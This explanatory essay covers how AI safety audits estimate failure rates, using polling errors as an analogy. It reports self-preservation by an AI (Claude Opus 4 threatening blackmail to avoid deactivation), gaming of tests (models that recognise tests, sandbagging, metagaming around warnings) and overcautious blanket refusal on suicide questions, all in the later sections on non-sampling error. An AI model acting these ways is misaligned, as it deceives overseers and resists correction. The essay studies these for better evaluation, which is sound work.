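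Yang and colleagues chose more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. They trained a copy of the model to produce each event more often, with a penalty that kept the copy close to the original. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate after training, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million fell within about 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16) of the true probability, on average across events. These estimates are rough but still useful, because 128 samples from the original model would almost certainly contain no such event.

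The main danger is what Yang and colleagues call under-coverage. An unsafe copy may produce one type of failure very often but hardly ever produce another type that accounts for most of the original's failures. The estimate will then usually be far too low, but it will occasionally be far too high because one of the rarely sampled failures appears and receives an enormous weight. The sample may contain no sign of the problem.

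### Extrapolating back to the safe model

Reichherzer and colleagues avoid some of this danger by measuring how quickly failures become rarer as a model becomes safer. They take two versions of a model, one with less safety training and one with more, and place them on a scale at 0 and −1. Values above 0 push the probability of each token further in the direction opposite to the training:

log *p*(α) = log *p*(less safe) + α × [log *p*(less safe) − log *p*(safer)] + constant

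In their coding example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at α = 4.5. The probabilities of those 124 responses show how fast the failure rate changes there, so one batch is enough to draw a straight line for the logarithm of the rate. If each step down the scale cut the rate to a fifth, for instance, the safer model, 5.5 steps below, would have a failure rate of 12.1%/5^5.5, or about 1 in 58,000.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000. In one task, the amplified sample contained none of the types of failure found in the direct count. The importance sampling estimate from that sample was 1.3% of the true rate, while the straight-line estimate was 131%. When the sample included nearly all the types, importance sampling was usually closer, and the straight-line estimate was once five times too high. An auditor can't tell whether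 her sample includes most of the types without doing the direct count she is trying to avoid. The results cover only one model, Qwen3-8B, on short pieces of code.

Another October 2026 proposal, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), samples from the original model and needs no unsafe version. It periodically moves the remaining budget to the unfinished responses that seem most likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activations. Liu and colleagues report that this is more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety tasks.

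Developers and anyone testing a model with public weights can use methods that rely on activations or token probabilities. An outside auditor who can only send prompts and read responses can still oversample risky categories, or sample each prompt many times and extrapolate from the prompts that produce failures most often.

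## How accurate have polls and election forecasts been about their own uncertainty?

Election polls miss the result by about twice as much as their margins of error imply. In two large studies of US polls, the 95% intervals from late in a campaign contained the result only 60% to 88% of the time. Like a rapid audit, a poll estimates a full result from a small sample and states a margin of error. The election then shows whether the result fell within that margin.

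### What the margin of error covers

A poll of 800 people usually comes with a margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. This is the textbook 95% interval for an evenly divided electorate, 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/800). It applies to one candidate's share of the vote. In a two-candidate race, every point one candidate gains is a point the other loses, so the margin of error on the lead is twice as large, or 7 points.

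The calculation assumes that the 800 people are a simple random sample of those who will vote. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) lists four kinds of error that the calculation leaves out. Frame error arises when the list a pollster samples from doesn't match the voters, for example because it includes many people who won't vote. Nonresponse error arises when those who answer differ from those who don't, and more than 90% of the people contacted for election polls don't answer. Measurement error arises when the wording or order of the questions affects the responses, and specification error arises when respondents understand a question differently from the pollster. Voters can also change their minds after the poll.

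Pollsters try to correct some of these errors by weighting respondents, much as an auditor weights results from prompts she has oversampled. Weighting can reduce bias, but it usually increases variance because a few people's answers count for more. Accounting for the weights would make the standard error about 30% larger for some leading polls, yet most pollsters report the margin of error for a simple random sample.

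### Twice the expected error

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level US elections between 1998 and 2014. They used the Republican's share of the two-party vote, which leaves out undecided voters and smaller parties. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points.

| Office | Polls | Typical error | Expected from random sampling | Share of 95% intervals containing the result | Average bias shared by an election's polls |
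|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 1,646 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 1,079 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President | 1,496 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

The size of the errors explains almost all of the low coverage. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, an interval designed for a standard deviation of 2.0 will contain the result 71% of the time, close to the 73% for Senate polls. The same calculation gives 88% for presidential polls, matching the measured figure. The margin would have to be about 7 points instead of 4 to cover 95% of Senate results. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post that uses the same data, calls this wider margin the total margin of error.

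The last column comes from a statistical model that splits each poll's error into two parts:

poll result − election result = bias shared by all polls of that election + that poll's own error

The model can separate the two parts because most elections had several polls. If five polls of one race all miss by about 3 points in the same direction, the shared bias is probably large. To check that the model wasn't finding bias where none existed, the researchers fitted it to simulated random polls of the same elections. The model estimated an average bias of only 0.2 points in those simulated polls.

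Averaging polls doesn't remove a shared bias. The average of 20 random polls of 800 people each would have a margin of error of only 0.8 points, but if all 20 overestimated a candidate by 2 points, so would their average. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that pollsters share errors because they miss the same hard-to-reach people and use similar methods to predict who will vote. Biases in different races in the same state were also correlated, at between 0.39 and 0.50. British polls share errors too. *A Moving Target?*, a study of 794 polls from 21 general elections, finds that a substantial part of the variation in polling error is between elections rather than between polls of the same election.

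Voters who change their minds late in the campaign explain little of the error in US polls. In a second set of 7,040 polls from the last 100 days of campaigns, the typical error was about the same a month before the vote as a week before.

Kotak and Moore found even lower coverage in *Election polls are 95% confident but only 60% accurate* (Behavioral Science & Policy, 2022). They examined 1,931 polls for US presidential elections and for the Iowa and New Hampshire primaries between 2008 and 2020, which gave 6,654 estimates of individual candidates' shares. The 95% confidence intervals contained the candidate's actual share about 60% of the time in the last week before the vote, and about 40% of the time a year before.

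Kotak and Moore calculate that the margins would have to be twice as wide in the last week before an election, and more than three times as wide a year earlier, to contain 95% of the results. They may have found lower coverage than Shirani-Mehr and colleagues partly because of undecided voters. If a poll gives two candidates 46% each and leaves 8% undecided, both will probably do better than their polled share, even if the sample is perfect. Including primaries may also have lowered coverage, though the difference between primaries and general elections was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11).

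### Errors in 45 countries

*Election Polling Errors across Time and Space* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2018) uses 30,916 national polls for 351 elections in 45 countries, from 1942 to 2017. Jennings and Wlezien averaged all the polls for each day and measured how far each party's or candidate's average was from its share of the vote. The mean absolute error was close to 4 percentage points 150 to 200 days before an election, about 3 points at 50 days, and just under 2 points on the eve of the vote.

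Polling error falls faster before presidential elections than before legislative ones. It was 5.9 points for presidential elections and 3.3 for legislative ones 200 days before the vote, probably because voters decide on parties earlier than on individual candidates. By the last day, the two errors were almost equal. An early poll can therefore measure current opinion accurately but predict the result poorly, just as an audit of an early checkpoint can be accurate about that checkpoint but wrong about the released model.

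Jennings and Wlezien had sample sizes for polls in 16 countries, so they could calculate how much error to expect from chance. In the last week before the election, random sampling alone would have produced a mean absolute error of 0.7 points, but the actual error was 1.8 points. Both figures are for averages of several polls, so chance accounts for less of the error than it would in a single poll.

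Polls have not become less accurate over the decades. Their mean error in the last week before an election was 2.1 points in the 1940s and 1950s and 2.0 points from 2000 onwards. In the 11 countries with regular polls since 1977, it fell by about 0.8 points over 40 years. In the United States, the share of people who answer surveys dropped from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012, but better weighting may have made up for this. A low response rate also does no harm by itself if the people who answer would vote the same way as those who don't.

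### The 2026 midterms

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, polls correctly indicated large Democratic gains but underestimated their size. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) compares polls with near-complete results in 27 races for governor and the Senate. The polls underestimated the Democrat's lead in every race except the one for governor of Pennsylvania. They underestimated it by about 4 points on average across all 27 races, and by as much as 8.9 points in Texas and Georgia. The corresponding errors in a candidate's share of the vote are half as large.

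If the error in each race had been equally likely to go in either direction, independently of the others, the chance of at least 26 errors in one direction would have been about 1 in 2.4 million. Pew's figures for the individual races give a mean squared error of 26.4, and the square of the average error (4.2 points) is 17.7. By the identity from the first section, the error shared by all the races therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the mean squared error, and differences between races account for the rest.

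*The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) covers more races, including House races, and reports an average miss of 3.5 points. The typical miss since 1998 was 2.8 points, and only 1998, 2016 and 2020 were worse than 2026. Pew's comparison with 2024 is similar. If the average error ends up at 4 to 5 points, it will be slightly larger than in 2024's state polls for president and the Senate, and about the same as in that year's polls for governor.

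Polls underestimated support for Donald Trump in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Many pollsters responded by weighting their samples by how respondents said they had voted in earlier elections or which party they supported. According to Neal Rothschild's Axios article *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (2026), nearly 70% of national polls used this kind of weighting in 2024. It may have contributed to the polling errors in 2026.

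Morris, who runs polls himself, blames the models that pollsters use to predict who will vote. He weighted his own samples to match Trump's narrow win in 2024. Respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had favoured Kamala Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, and a large survey of actual voters found nearly the same margin, about 5 points. In his September and October polls, these respondents favoured Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. He concludes that pollsters reached a representative group of people but wrongly predicted which of them would vote, and that models relying heavily on past voting did worst.

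Morris's evidence fits that explanation but doesn't establish it because, as he acknowledges, his check would not detect a shortage of respondents who had switched from Trump to the Democrats. Pew considers it too early to identify the causes, because reliable data on who voted take months to compile.

A pollster's record in one election is also weak evidence of its skill. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, ranked five organisations by their final polls in six close Senate races. The average error in the lead ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times/Siena poll to 7.15 for Emerson. But Emerson polled only four of the six races, which could explain part of the gap. Every poll that missed by more than 5 points underestimated the Democrat, which again suggests a common cause rather than separate mistakes.

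### Why a huge sample can be worse than a small one

Pollsters could eliminate nearly all chance error by surveying millions of people, but the shared errors would remain. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the error of any sample average, whether or not the sample is random.

Let *x* be each person's answer, for example 1 for a vote for Trump and 0 for any other. Let *R* be 1 if the person is in the sample and 0 if not, and let *f* be the share of the population in the sample. The sample average is the population average of *R* × *x*, divided by *f*. By the definition of covariance,

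average of (*R* × *x*) = covariance of *R* and *x* + *f* × (population average of *x*)

Dividing by *f* and subtracting the population average leaves

error = (covariance of *R* and *x*) / *f*

A covariance is the correlation *ρ* times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), as for any variable that is 1 with frequency *f* and 0 otherwise. With *σ* for the standard deviation of *x*, the formula becomes

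error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The correlation *ρ* measures whether people with one answer are more likely to be in the sample than people with another. The formula holds however people came to be in the sample, whether they were randomly selected for a poll or volunteered on a website.

Suppose that 1% of a population is in the sample and the correlation is 0.005, which is too small to see on any graph. The error is then 0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × *σ*, or about 0.05*σ*. For a close election, *σ* is 0.5, so the error is 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of *n* people has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*, and setting this equal to 0.05*σ* gives *n* ≈ 400. In general,

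effective sample size ≈ *f* / ((1 − *f*) × *ρ*²)

If the correlation between how people vote and whether they report their vote is 0.005, a sample of 1% of the population is only as accurate as a random sample of about 400 people. This is true whether the sample is 10,000 people from a city of a million or 2.3 million of the roughly 230 million eligible US voters. For the US sample, that is equivalent to losing 99.98% of the responses. Meng uses the US example for the 2016 election, based on a large survey in which Trump voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. In the same survey, Trump's actual share of the vote tended to be further outside the 95% intervals in states with more voters.

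This happens because random sampling produces much smaller correlations in large populations. In a simple random sample, the correlation is zero on average and its typical size is 1/√(*N* − 1), where *N* is the population size. For 230 million voters, the typical size is about 0.00007, so a correlation of 0.005 is 76 times the typical size. For the auditor's 2,000 prompts, the typical size is 0.022. Putting 0.022 into Meng's formula, with *f* = 5% and a failure rate of 12%, gives an error of about 3.2 points, the same as the standard error calculated earlier.

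Such errors could be measured in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination because health authorities were counting the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* examines a survey on Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week and a US Census Bureau survey with about 75,000. By May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau survey by 14. By the usual formula, a random sample of 250,000 would have a margin of error of 0.2 points. A random sample of seven to nine people would typically have an error of 17 points.

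*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same in India, comparing an online survey with a median of 25,000 responses to a designed survey with 2,700. The larger survey overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, and the smaller one by 14. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that only 5 of 34 surveys had 95% intervals consistent with the official vaccination rate for adults under 60. The median absolute error was 9.8 points.

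These errors are unusually large, partly because people who answer surveys differ greatly on this subject from those who don't. Political pollsters have had decades of elections to find and correct the worst biases in their polls.

### Checking a probability

An election forecast combines polls with other information, such as the state of the economy, to give each candidate a probability of winning. No single result can show that a probability was wrong, unless the forecaster gave 0% or 100%.

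Checking calibration means grouping many forecasts by their stated probability and counting how often the events happened. If a forecaster gave 40 candidates a 70% chance each, about 28 should have won. If the races were independent, the number of winners would usually fall between 22 and 34 by chance, so even 40 forecasts give only a rough check.

Good calibration doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who gave the Democrat a 50% chance in every race would be well calibrated if each party won half of them, but would not have identified a single likely winner. The Brier score takes account of both calibration and how well the forecasts separate winners from losers. It is the average of

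(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table shows the scores of three published forecasts. The first figure comes from Kotak and Moore, the second from Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, and the third from Gelman (2021), in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting*.

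| Forecast | Chance of winning | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight, Clinton in 2016 | 71% | Lost | 0.50 |
| New York Times, Clinton in 2016 | 85% | Lost | 0.72 |
| The Economist, Biden in 2020 | 97% | Won | 0.0009 |

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

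Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The second is the unavoidable uncertainty of the event. Over one or two elections, that uncertainty affects scores far more than the differences between forecasters do. Even if both probabilities were exactly right, someone who had made the second and third forecasts in the table would average 0.36, which is worse than answering 50% both times.

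The political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood argued in 2024 that it could take decades to millennia to establish how reliable forecasts of US presidential elections are. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose a forecaster gives the favourite an 85% chance in every presidential election, but the true chance is 71%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would take about 60 elections, or 240 years. Showing that a rival who always answers 71% has the better Brier score would take about 330 elections, or 1,300 years.

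After each election, forecasters can check their predictions against results in 50 states and hundreds of congressional races, as well as the overall winner. They can check predicted vote shares as well as probabilities of winning, and a 6-point error in a predicted share is more informative than the fact that the favourite lost. But errors are shared across races, so these results provide far less evidence than the same number of independent results would.

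### One election is close to one test

A forecaster who treats polling errors in different states as independent will be much too confident about the overall winner, even if the probability for each state is accurate. If a candidate is slightly ahead in five states and has a 25% chance of losing each, the chance of losing all five is about 1 in 1,000 (0.25⁵) if the errors are independent, but 25% if the same error applies everywhere. In 2016, Trump did only about 2 points better than forecasts of the national vote, but that was enough for him to win nearly all the important close states.

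Shared errors also make the forecasts harder to check. The design effect for groups of related prompts applies here, with an election in place of a scenario. If two-thirds of the variance in polling error were shared between races, as the 2026 results suggest, the intraclass correlation would be 0.67. For estimating how far polls lean towards one party in a typical year, 27 races in one election would then be worth

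27 / (1 + 26 × 0.67) ≈ 1.5 independent races

More races in the same year would hardly help, because the number can never exceed 1/0.67, which is also about 1.5. The 0.67 comes from a single year with an unusually large error, so an election in a typical year probably provides somewhat more evidence.

So one bad year doesn't prove that a forecaster's intervals are too narrow. Suppose the forecaster allows for shared errors correctly, so that 95% of the intervals contain the result in the long run. In most years nearly all of them will, but in one election in 20 the shared error will be large enough that we should expect at least 27% of the intervals to miss, or about seven races out of 27. A year in which every interval contains the result is also weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough.

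### What carries over to AI audits

Unlike a pollster, whose respondents can decline to answer, an auditor can draw prompts at random and get a result for every one, since even a model's refusal is a result. The studies of benchmark subsets found that the textbook formulas describe the error well when prompts are drawn at random from a fixed set. If the auditor only wants to estimate the full-set score, it would be a mistake to double the margin of error just because polls need it.

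This advantage depends on keeping every result. If an agent test crashes or runs out of time more often on hard tasks, leaving out the unfinished runs biases the estimate, as nonresponse does in a poll.

A sample's accuracy also depends on drawing it at random. If a file lists the plain requests before the attacks, an auditor who ran the first 100 lines would find 2 failures on average instead of 12, an error of −10 percentage points. By Meng's formula, this corresponds to a correlation of only −0.07 between being in the sample and being a failure. Those 100 prompts would estimate the failure rate about as accurately as 11 drawn at random.

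Even a random sample of prompts can misrepresent what users will ask, just as a random sample of registered voters can misrepresent the people who vote. Polls' past errors are therefore a better guide than the textbook margin of error to how far an audit's estimate may be from the failure rate in actual use. They are probably an optimistic guide, since pollsters at least know roughly who votes.

Auditors can share errors, as pollsters can when they use similar turnout models. If five organisations test an AI model on the same public prompts with the same grader, their agreement is weak evidence that the result is right.

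The doubts about political weighting in 2026 also resemble a problem from the studies of selected test items. Weighting a poll by past votes relies on the new electorate resembling the old one, so it can fail when the electorate changes a lot, which is when people most want to know the result.

Changes are easier to measure than levels. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out that a constant bias cancels when a pollster tracks changes in a candidate's support over time. It also cancels when two versions of a model are compared on the same prompts, provided the prompts bias both results equally.

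Shirani-Mehr and colleagues also recommend that pollsters add their average past errors to the margins they report. To do the same, auditors would need a record of early estimates, their stated intervals, and the later full results. The subset studies don't provide one, because the researchers drew their samples from runs that were already complete. This method tests random sampling, but not the intervals auditors publish under time pressure.

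A track record for audit intervals would take much less time to build than one for presidential forecasts. An auditor could write down an interval before each full evaluation and then check it against the result. If the intervals had 95% coverage, four or more misses in 20 independent audits would occur only 1.6% of the time. If they had the 73% coverage of Senate polls, that many misses would occur 83% of the time. Each audit would need its own draw of prompts, or the 20 audits would share an error, as polls of different races in one election do.

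## Which errors remain however many tests an AI audit runs?

Running more tests doesn't correct errors caused by prompts that differ from real use, weak testing methods, testing the wrong model version, a model that recognises the test, or grading mistakes. These non-sampling errors can be much larger than chance error. If a grader misses 10% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, a true failure rate of 2% will be reported as 6.7% on average, whether the auditor runs 100 prompts or 100,000.

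### Single messages and long conversations

Many safety tests send the model one message and grade its reply. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which bases its recommendations on the company's own experience, argues that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes its warning that people get harmful information through gradual escalation, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from Anthropic in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless on its own.

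Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 1% of first messages. If its earlier replies were safe, it gives one to 1% of second messages, 3% of third, 10% of fourth and 25% of fifth. The share of five-message conversations with at least one harmful reply is then

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 36%

An audit that tests only single messages would put the failure rate at about 1%, and a larger sample would only make that estimate more precise. In Meng's formula, testing only single messages creates a correlation between failing and being left out of the sample, and testing more of them would not remove it.

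Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails a conversation if any of its replies is inappropriate, so its failure rate depends on conversation length. A model with a constant 1% chance of failure per reply would fail 5% of conversations with five replies and 18% of those with 20. Auditors should therefore compare failure rates only for conversations of similar length. The simulated user may also be more or less persistent than real users.

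Running more tests doesn't help if they measure the wrong thing. A model that refuses every question about suicide will do well on a test that counts refusals as successes, but a person in crisis may need support and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals. It also warns that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and on the order of the answer options. An auditor who ran 100,000 multiple-choice questions would have a precise estimate of how the model answers that format, but its answers to open-ended questions could still differ.

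### Weak elicitation in a short testing window

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by improving its instructions, giving it better tools or allowing it more attempts. In a test of dangerous capabilities, poor elicitation makes the model look less capable than it is. An auditor with only a few days has little time to improve elicitation.

OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest how much the setup can matter. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when working alone and 91.9% in a mode that shares the work among several agents. Sharing the work cut the failure rate by more than a quarter, from 11.2% to 8.1%. Part of the gain could be luck, since it would amount to fewer than three tasks on a benchmark the size of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89.

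The number of attempts can matter more. A model that finds a security hole in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of finding it at least once in ten independent attempts. If an attacker can easily check which attempt worked, the 65% figure is the relevant one.

Anthropic has acknowledged that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step, but believed the effect was small. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies underestimate their models' capabilities in this way and share too little information for outsiders to tell by how much. An auditor can roughly estimate the gap by putting extra effort into a few tasks. If a better setup raised the number of successes on 20 tasks from four to nine, for example, running another 200 tasks with the old setup would be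 a poor use of her time.

Chance error can raise or lower a capability score, but weak elicitation almost always lowers it. A high score from a quick test is therefore stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous capability than a low score is evidence that it lacks one.

### When the tested version isn't the released one

More tests of an early checkpoint can't show what a later one can do. The released version may be more capable. In AISI's simulated network attacks, for example, the later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was probably more capable than the earlier one.

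The tested version can also be more capable than the released one. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released version. An estimate based on that early version would be too high for the released model. But Anthropic was also using another model internally. METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and Mowshowitz says this estimate refers to the internal model. Whether a test of the early version overestimates or underestimates the danger therefore depends on whether the auditor is assessing public release or the developer's own use.

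METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version. By comparing a model with and without its safeguards, an auditor can separate what the model can do from what the safeguards prevent. To estimate what users will experience, she also needs to test the product they use. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises researchers to test a model through the same access route as the public.

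### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use. Suppose it recognises a share *a* of the test prompts and always behaves safely on those, but otherwise fails as often as it would with real users. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − *a*) × failure rate in use

If *a* is 20%, a failure rate of 15% in use appears as 12% in the test. If *a* is 90%, the same rate appears as 1.5%. The auditor can't correct the result without knowing *a*, and she can't learn *a* by counting failures.

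An auditor could count how often the model mentions that it might be in a test, but that is an unreliable measure of how well it recognises tests. In tests for sabotage of safety research, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when the testers asked the models directly to tell tests from real use, Opus 4.5 was slightly better, by 2 to 3 percentage points in some settings.

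According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that the methods for measuring this are imperfect. The Risk Report considers "sandbagging" too, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities.

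A model that recognises a test may behave worse in it than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test measures. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test made them look less safe than they were. OpenAI suggests this was partly because of what the models thought the test was measuring. For instance, a model might try to get round a warning if it thinks the warning is part of a puzzle.

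In the same study, models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. A test that models recognise can therefore still be useful for comparing them, even if it gives the wrong failure rate for each. This might not hold for a new model that is much better at spotting tests than the others.

### Examples chosen because they are striking

In May 2025, Anthropic gave several models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to deactivate the chatbot and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* points out that most news coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had set out to make the model blackmail the user, and had tried repeatedly. If a model proposed emailing the chief executive instead, the researchers added a line to its instructions saying he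 was on a plane and out of reach.

In July 2025, AISI criticised how researchers test AI for scheming, or secretly acting against the wishes of the people in charge. It said many of these tests "hinge on anecdotal evidence", lack hypotheses and control conditions, and lead to exaggerated conclusions. It compared them to 1970s studies in which researchers misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language.

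Researchers who build such demonstrations reply that extreme examples help identify real dangers. The examples show what a model can do in particular circumstances, even if they don't prove it will do so in ordinary use. Aengus Lynch, the blackmail study's lead author, told Transformer that he wanted to educate people about the risks and that a deliberately shocking demonstration was the best way.

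This defence is sound for the claim that a model can behave in a certain way, since one confirmed case proves it. AISI's criticism applies to claims about how often the model does so, or why. To test whether a model blackmails people to protect itself, for instance, researchers would need to run the same scenario without the plan to deactivate the model. If the model made threats just as often, self-preservation would not explain them.

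Choosing the most striking of many results also exaggerates the rate. Suppose researchers try 50 scenarios, run each 20 times, and publish the one with the most failures. If the model has a 5% chance of failing in every scenario, the chance that at least one scenario produces four or more failures is

1 − 0.984⁵⁰ = 55%

where 0.984 is the chance of three or fewer failures in one scenario. More often than not, then, the published scenario would show a failure rate of at least 20%, four times the true one. Running it again with fresh attempts would remove this exaggeration, but would still say nothing about how often such a situation arises in real use.

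OpenAI first gives AI agents a large computing budget to search for ways a model might misbehave. The agents change the tasks as they learn what works. When the search exposes a gap in OpenAI's existing tests, the company validates the finding and builds a fixed test around it. It can then use that test to measure whether the behaviour becomes more or less common from one model to the next.

### How a 2% failure rate becomes 6.7%

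A grader can miss unsafe responses or flag safe ones. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe responses it passes. Suppose the auditor runs all 2,000 prompts, the model gives 40 unsafe responses (2%), and her grader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Responses | Flagged as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 40 | 36 |
| Safe | 1,960 | 98 |
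| Total | 2,000 | 134 |

The reported failure rate is 134/2,000 = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Only 27% of the flagged responses are unsafe, and the rest are false alarms, because there are 49 safe responses for every unsafe one.

With *p* for the true failure rate, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, the expected reported rate is

*q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

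Solving for *p* gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 = 2%. If the same grader had produced the auditor's original result of 12 failures in 100, the corrected rate would be (0.12 − 0.05)/0.85 = 8.2%.

The formula can give a negative estimate. With 3 failures in 100 responses, it gives −2.4%, because a grader with 95% specificity should flag about 5 in 100 even if all are safe. The auditor could report zero, but she should also consider whether the grader's specificity is higher than 95%.

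### The uncertainty that the correction adds

The auditor has to estimate the grader's error rates by comparing its grades with those of human experts, and these estimates have chance errors of their own. If she measures sensitivity on *m*₁ unsafe responses and specificity on *m*₀ safe ones, the variance of the corrected rate from *n* graded responses is approximately

[ *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

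When failures are rare, the sensitivity term is tiny because it is multiplied by *p*², while the specificity term is multiplied by nearly 1. The table gives the standard error of the corrected rate, in percentage points, for a true rate of 2% and independently drawn prompts.

| Responses graded by the machine | Grader's error rates known exactly | Measured on 100 unsafe and 100 safe responses | Measured on 100 unsafe and 2,000 safe responses |
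|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

If human experts have checked the grader on only 100 safe responses, increasing the number of machine-graded responses from 2,000 to 100,000 hardly reduces the standard error. It stays at about 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the failure rate being estimated. Having experts check more safe responses reduces the error much more.

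The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new model's responses as on the ones the experts checked. Anthropic gives reasons to doubt this. AI graders may favour longer responses or models from the same company, and may pass a harmful response because it includes a warning. Suppose two versions of a model each give unsafe responses to 10% of prompts, but the newer one adds warnings, which lower the grader's sensitivity from 90% to 60%. The reported failure rate would fall from 13.5% to 10.5%, even though the newer version is no safer. An auditor therefore can't assume that a grader's bias cancels out when comparing two models, even on the same prompts.

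Developers have begun to publish error rates for their graders. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a grader with these error rates would flag about 1.1% of all conversations, and only 7% of those would be harmful. The flags could still help in choosing which conversations a person should read, but the share of conversations flagged would be about ten times too high as an estimate of the rate of misuse. The true error rates are also uncertain, because the classifier used to measure them is itself an AI model.

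Human grades aren't always a reliable standard either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Its 92 pairs were selected partly because experienced researchers had strong opinions about them, yet human researchers agreed with the final labels only an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60% of the labels. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 69%, so this result barely distinguishes the model from chance. Judging research proposals is probably harder than recognising dangerous instructions, but experts can disagree about borderline safety cases too.

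### Combining many machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use machine grades without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. The machine grades every response, people grade a random sample of the same responses, and the auditor uses the difference between the two on the sample to correct the machine's overall rate:

estimate = machine's rate on all responses + (human rate on the sample − machine's rate on the sample)

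Suppose the machine flags 6.7% of the 2,000 responses. In a random sample of 200, it flags 13 (6.5%), while the human graders find 4 failures (2%). The estimated failure rate is 6.7% + (2% − 6.5%) = 2.2%. This estimate is unbiased even if the machine is a poor grader, as long as the sample is random and the human grades are right. AIPW, the corrected random sample described earlier, works the same way, with older models' results in place of the machine grades.

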